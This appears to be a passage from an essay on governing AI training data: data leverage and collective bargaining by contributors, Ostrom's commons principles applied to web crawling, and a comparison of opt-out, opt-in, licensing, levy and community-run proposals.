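Vincent and Pham also address the difficulty that AI models kept improving while these communities shrank. They suggest that programmers still produce knowledge when they fix a bug with an AI agent, but that the record now goes to the AI company instead of a public forum. They call this a "quasi-enclosure". The public still benefits from the record through cheap or free AI services. But a company can raise its prices or withdraw a service at any time, whereas Stack Overflow couldn't take back answers it had already published under an open licence.

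Many contributors do get something back, because they use chatbots, which some find more helpful than the forums were. But the benefit no longer depends on what someone contributed, and it doesn't pay for the forums' servers or give their volunteers credit.

### A share or a say

Vincent has also studied how contributors could claim more from AI companies. These companies depend on data that people produce, so he argues that people have "data leverage" and can withhold data, give it to a competitor, or deliberately corrupt it. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) gives an economic reason for contributors to act together. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero, and people who can't control access have little financial reason to produce more. The paper proposes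 that trusted organisations bargain on behalf of large groups over payment, permitted uses and reporting.

Few contributors, however, are indispensable. Vincent (2026), in *A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution*, concedes that larger training sets reduce each person's influence. One person's data might raise a model's accuracy from 80 to 90 percent in a dataset from ten people, but would make almost no difference in one from ten million. Skrenta made a similar point when he told *The Atlantic*, "Whatever you're saying, other people are saying too, on other sites." Fan and colleagues' test without news publishers partly supports him.

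*A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that even publishers may have little power if developers can do without licences. Better methods for measuring what each source contributes wouldn't change that. Vincent expects more leverage in specialised fields, where a few experts hold scarce data or can judge whether a model's answers are right. Medicine, where Fan and colleagues measured a clearer loss, may be one such field.

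Bargaining would therefore reward a medical publisher far more than a radio hobbyist. Small contributors can deserve a share without having the power to demand it, so they would probably need a law to get one. Leverage also conflicts with open sharing. Vincent suggests that people consider publishing less on the open web, or under stricter licences, until the rules are clearer. Elsewhere Vincent acknowledges that open knowledge depends on letting everyone copy, while a market for information depends on excluding people who don't pay.

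### Ostrom's principles and web crawling

Many of these writers call the web's shared text a commons. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that herders who share a pasture will ruin it, because each gets the whole benefit of an extra animal and bears only part of the damage. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that Hardin had described a pasture with no rules. She studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that communities had managed for generations, and found eight features that the long-lasting systems tended to share. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses these features to classify AI projects. The table applies them to web crawling, as listed in *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions*.

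| Principle | Web crawling | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Anyone could crawl, and no group had defined membership | No |
| Benefits in proportion to costs | Search engines sent visitors, but training crawlers sent few | For search only |
| Users help to make the rules | Robot authors agreed on robots.txt with little input from web authors | Partly |
| Monitoring | Server logs record visits, but outsiders can't see training | For fetching only |
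| Graduated sanctions | Owners could complain, block a crawler or sue, with no agreed steps | Barely |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Administrators emailed robot authors in 1994, and publishers now go to court | Mostly lost |
| Freedom to organise | Communities could set rules, but competition law may limit joint bargaining | Partly |
| Several connected levels of governance | Pages, sites and platforms had separate controls that often conflicted | No |

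Robots.txt worked best when the people who used it resembled the communities Ostrom studied. In 1994 few people wrote web robots, and they knew each other and depended on the same servers. In Ostrom's laboratory experiments, people overused a shared resource when they couldn't communicate and did much better once they could, which suggests why this mattered. By 2020 a company could take pages from an archive without contacting the sites they came from.

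Copying a page, unlike catching a fish, leaves it available to others, so Hardin's argument gives no reason to ration copies of a text. Garrido-Merchán, following Ostrom's later work with Charlotte Hess, locates the scarcity in hosting, checking and maintaining the text. Copyhype's *Will fair use undermine the open web* (2026) notes that about two-thirds of the research repositories that reported AI bots in a 2025 survey had suffered service disruptions. Sites also lose support when they lose readers who would have become editors, donors or subscribers.

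This makes speed limits and contributions to hosting costs easier to justify than limits on copying. The motives also differ. Fishers usually need next year's fish, while an AI company that already has a forum's archive may need the forum less, at least until the archived answers go out of date.

### Comparing the proposals

The main proposals for governing training data give the decision to different people:

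| Proposal | Who decides | Who is paid | Who is shut out | Data already taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out | Site owners, or platforms that set the default | Nobody, unless an owner refuses and then sells | Authors who can't change a site's settings | Usually stays in use, though developers can filter it from new models |
| Opt-in | Copyright owners | Owners who sell permission | Developers who can't find or pay owners | Depends on whether the rule covers old copies |
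| Collective licensing | An organisation that bargains for its members | Members, by an agreed formula | Authors outside the organisation and developers who can't pay | A contract can cover it for a fee |
| Levy | Legislators | Creators or a public fund | Owners who want to refuse | A charge on revenue can cover it |
| Public or community-run institutions | Members, trustees or a public body | Whoever maintains the data, and sometimes contributors | Developers who reject the conditions | Outside copies stay beyond their control |

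An opt-out burdens developers least and keeps most of the web available to small developers, but many owners never make a decision. Lawenda gives platforms three options: refuse training by default and tell customers, ask customers when they sign up, or set no default. Asking seems best if the aim is to find out what owners want. A simpler signal, such as the shared training token, would make refusing easier but wouldn't help authors who publish on other people's sites.

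An opt-in rule fits copyright's usual default and would give the hobbyist control without any technical knowledge. But EFF warns that private licences will entrench the richest and earliest companies. A rule that covered only new copying could make this worse, because established companies could keep what they had collected for free while newcomers paid for similar material. Opt-in might also change little on large platforms. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* notes that some companies revise their terms of service so that users have to accept training.

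Collective licensing would spare developers millions of separate negotiations. But competitors who agree on a price may break competition law, so Vincent and colleagues want governments to create clear exemptions. Members of a collective would also have to stop developers from getting the same text elsewhere. RadicalxChange's *Sectoral Data Bargaining* proposes that industries cooperate to build new datasets that developers couldn't already download.

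Under a levy, developers would pay a charge set by law and wouldn't need permission, much as many European countries charge for devices that people use to copy music and books. The royalty scheme proposed in India has the same basic design. A levy deals best with the financial part of the timing problem, because legislators can charge companies whose existing models were trained on old pages. But an illustrator who doesn't want to take part at any price couldn't refuse. The payments might also be small. If a levy raised $1 billion a year and divided it equally among the 34.2 million registered domains in Common Crawl's November 2026 release, each would get about $29. Vincent and colleagues briefly consider a "data-dependence tax" and doubt that regulation alone would be enough, because AI companies have political influence and it is difficult for countries to coordinate.

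Public and community-run institutions come closest to Ostrom's examples. In *Commons-Based Data Set Governance for AI*, Tarkowski and Warso (2024) propose shared datasets that create public value but resist capture by companies. One possible form is a data trust, whose trustee manages people's data and must act in their interests. Baack recommends intermediaries that would filter Common Crawl openly and be accountable for their choices. BigScience planned something similar for ROOTS before settling for a lighter version.

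These institutions can enforce conditions only on data that developers can't get elsewhere, so they are better suited to medical records, unpublished archives or new recordings of languages with few speakers than to ordinary web pages. The institutions also need money, and charging for access can look like a betrayal of openness. Khattar and Kostakis think Wikimedia's paid deals with AI companies come "uncomfortably close to enclosure". That seems too harsh as long as anyone can still copy Wikipedia for free. The criticism would be fair if Wikimedia let the free downloads get worse to sell more subscriptions.
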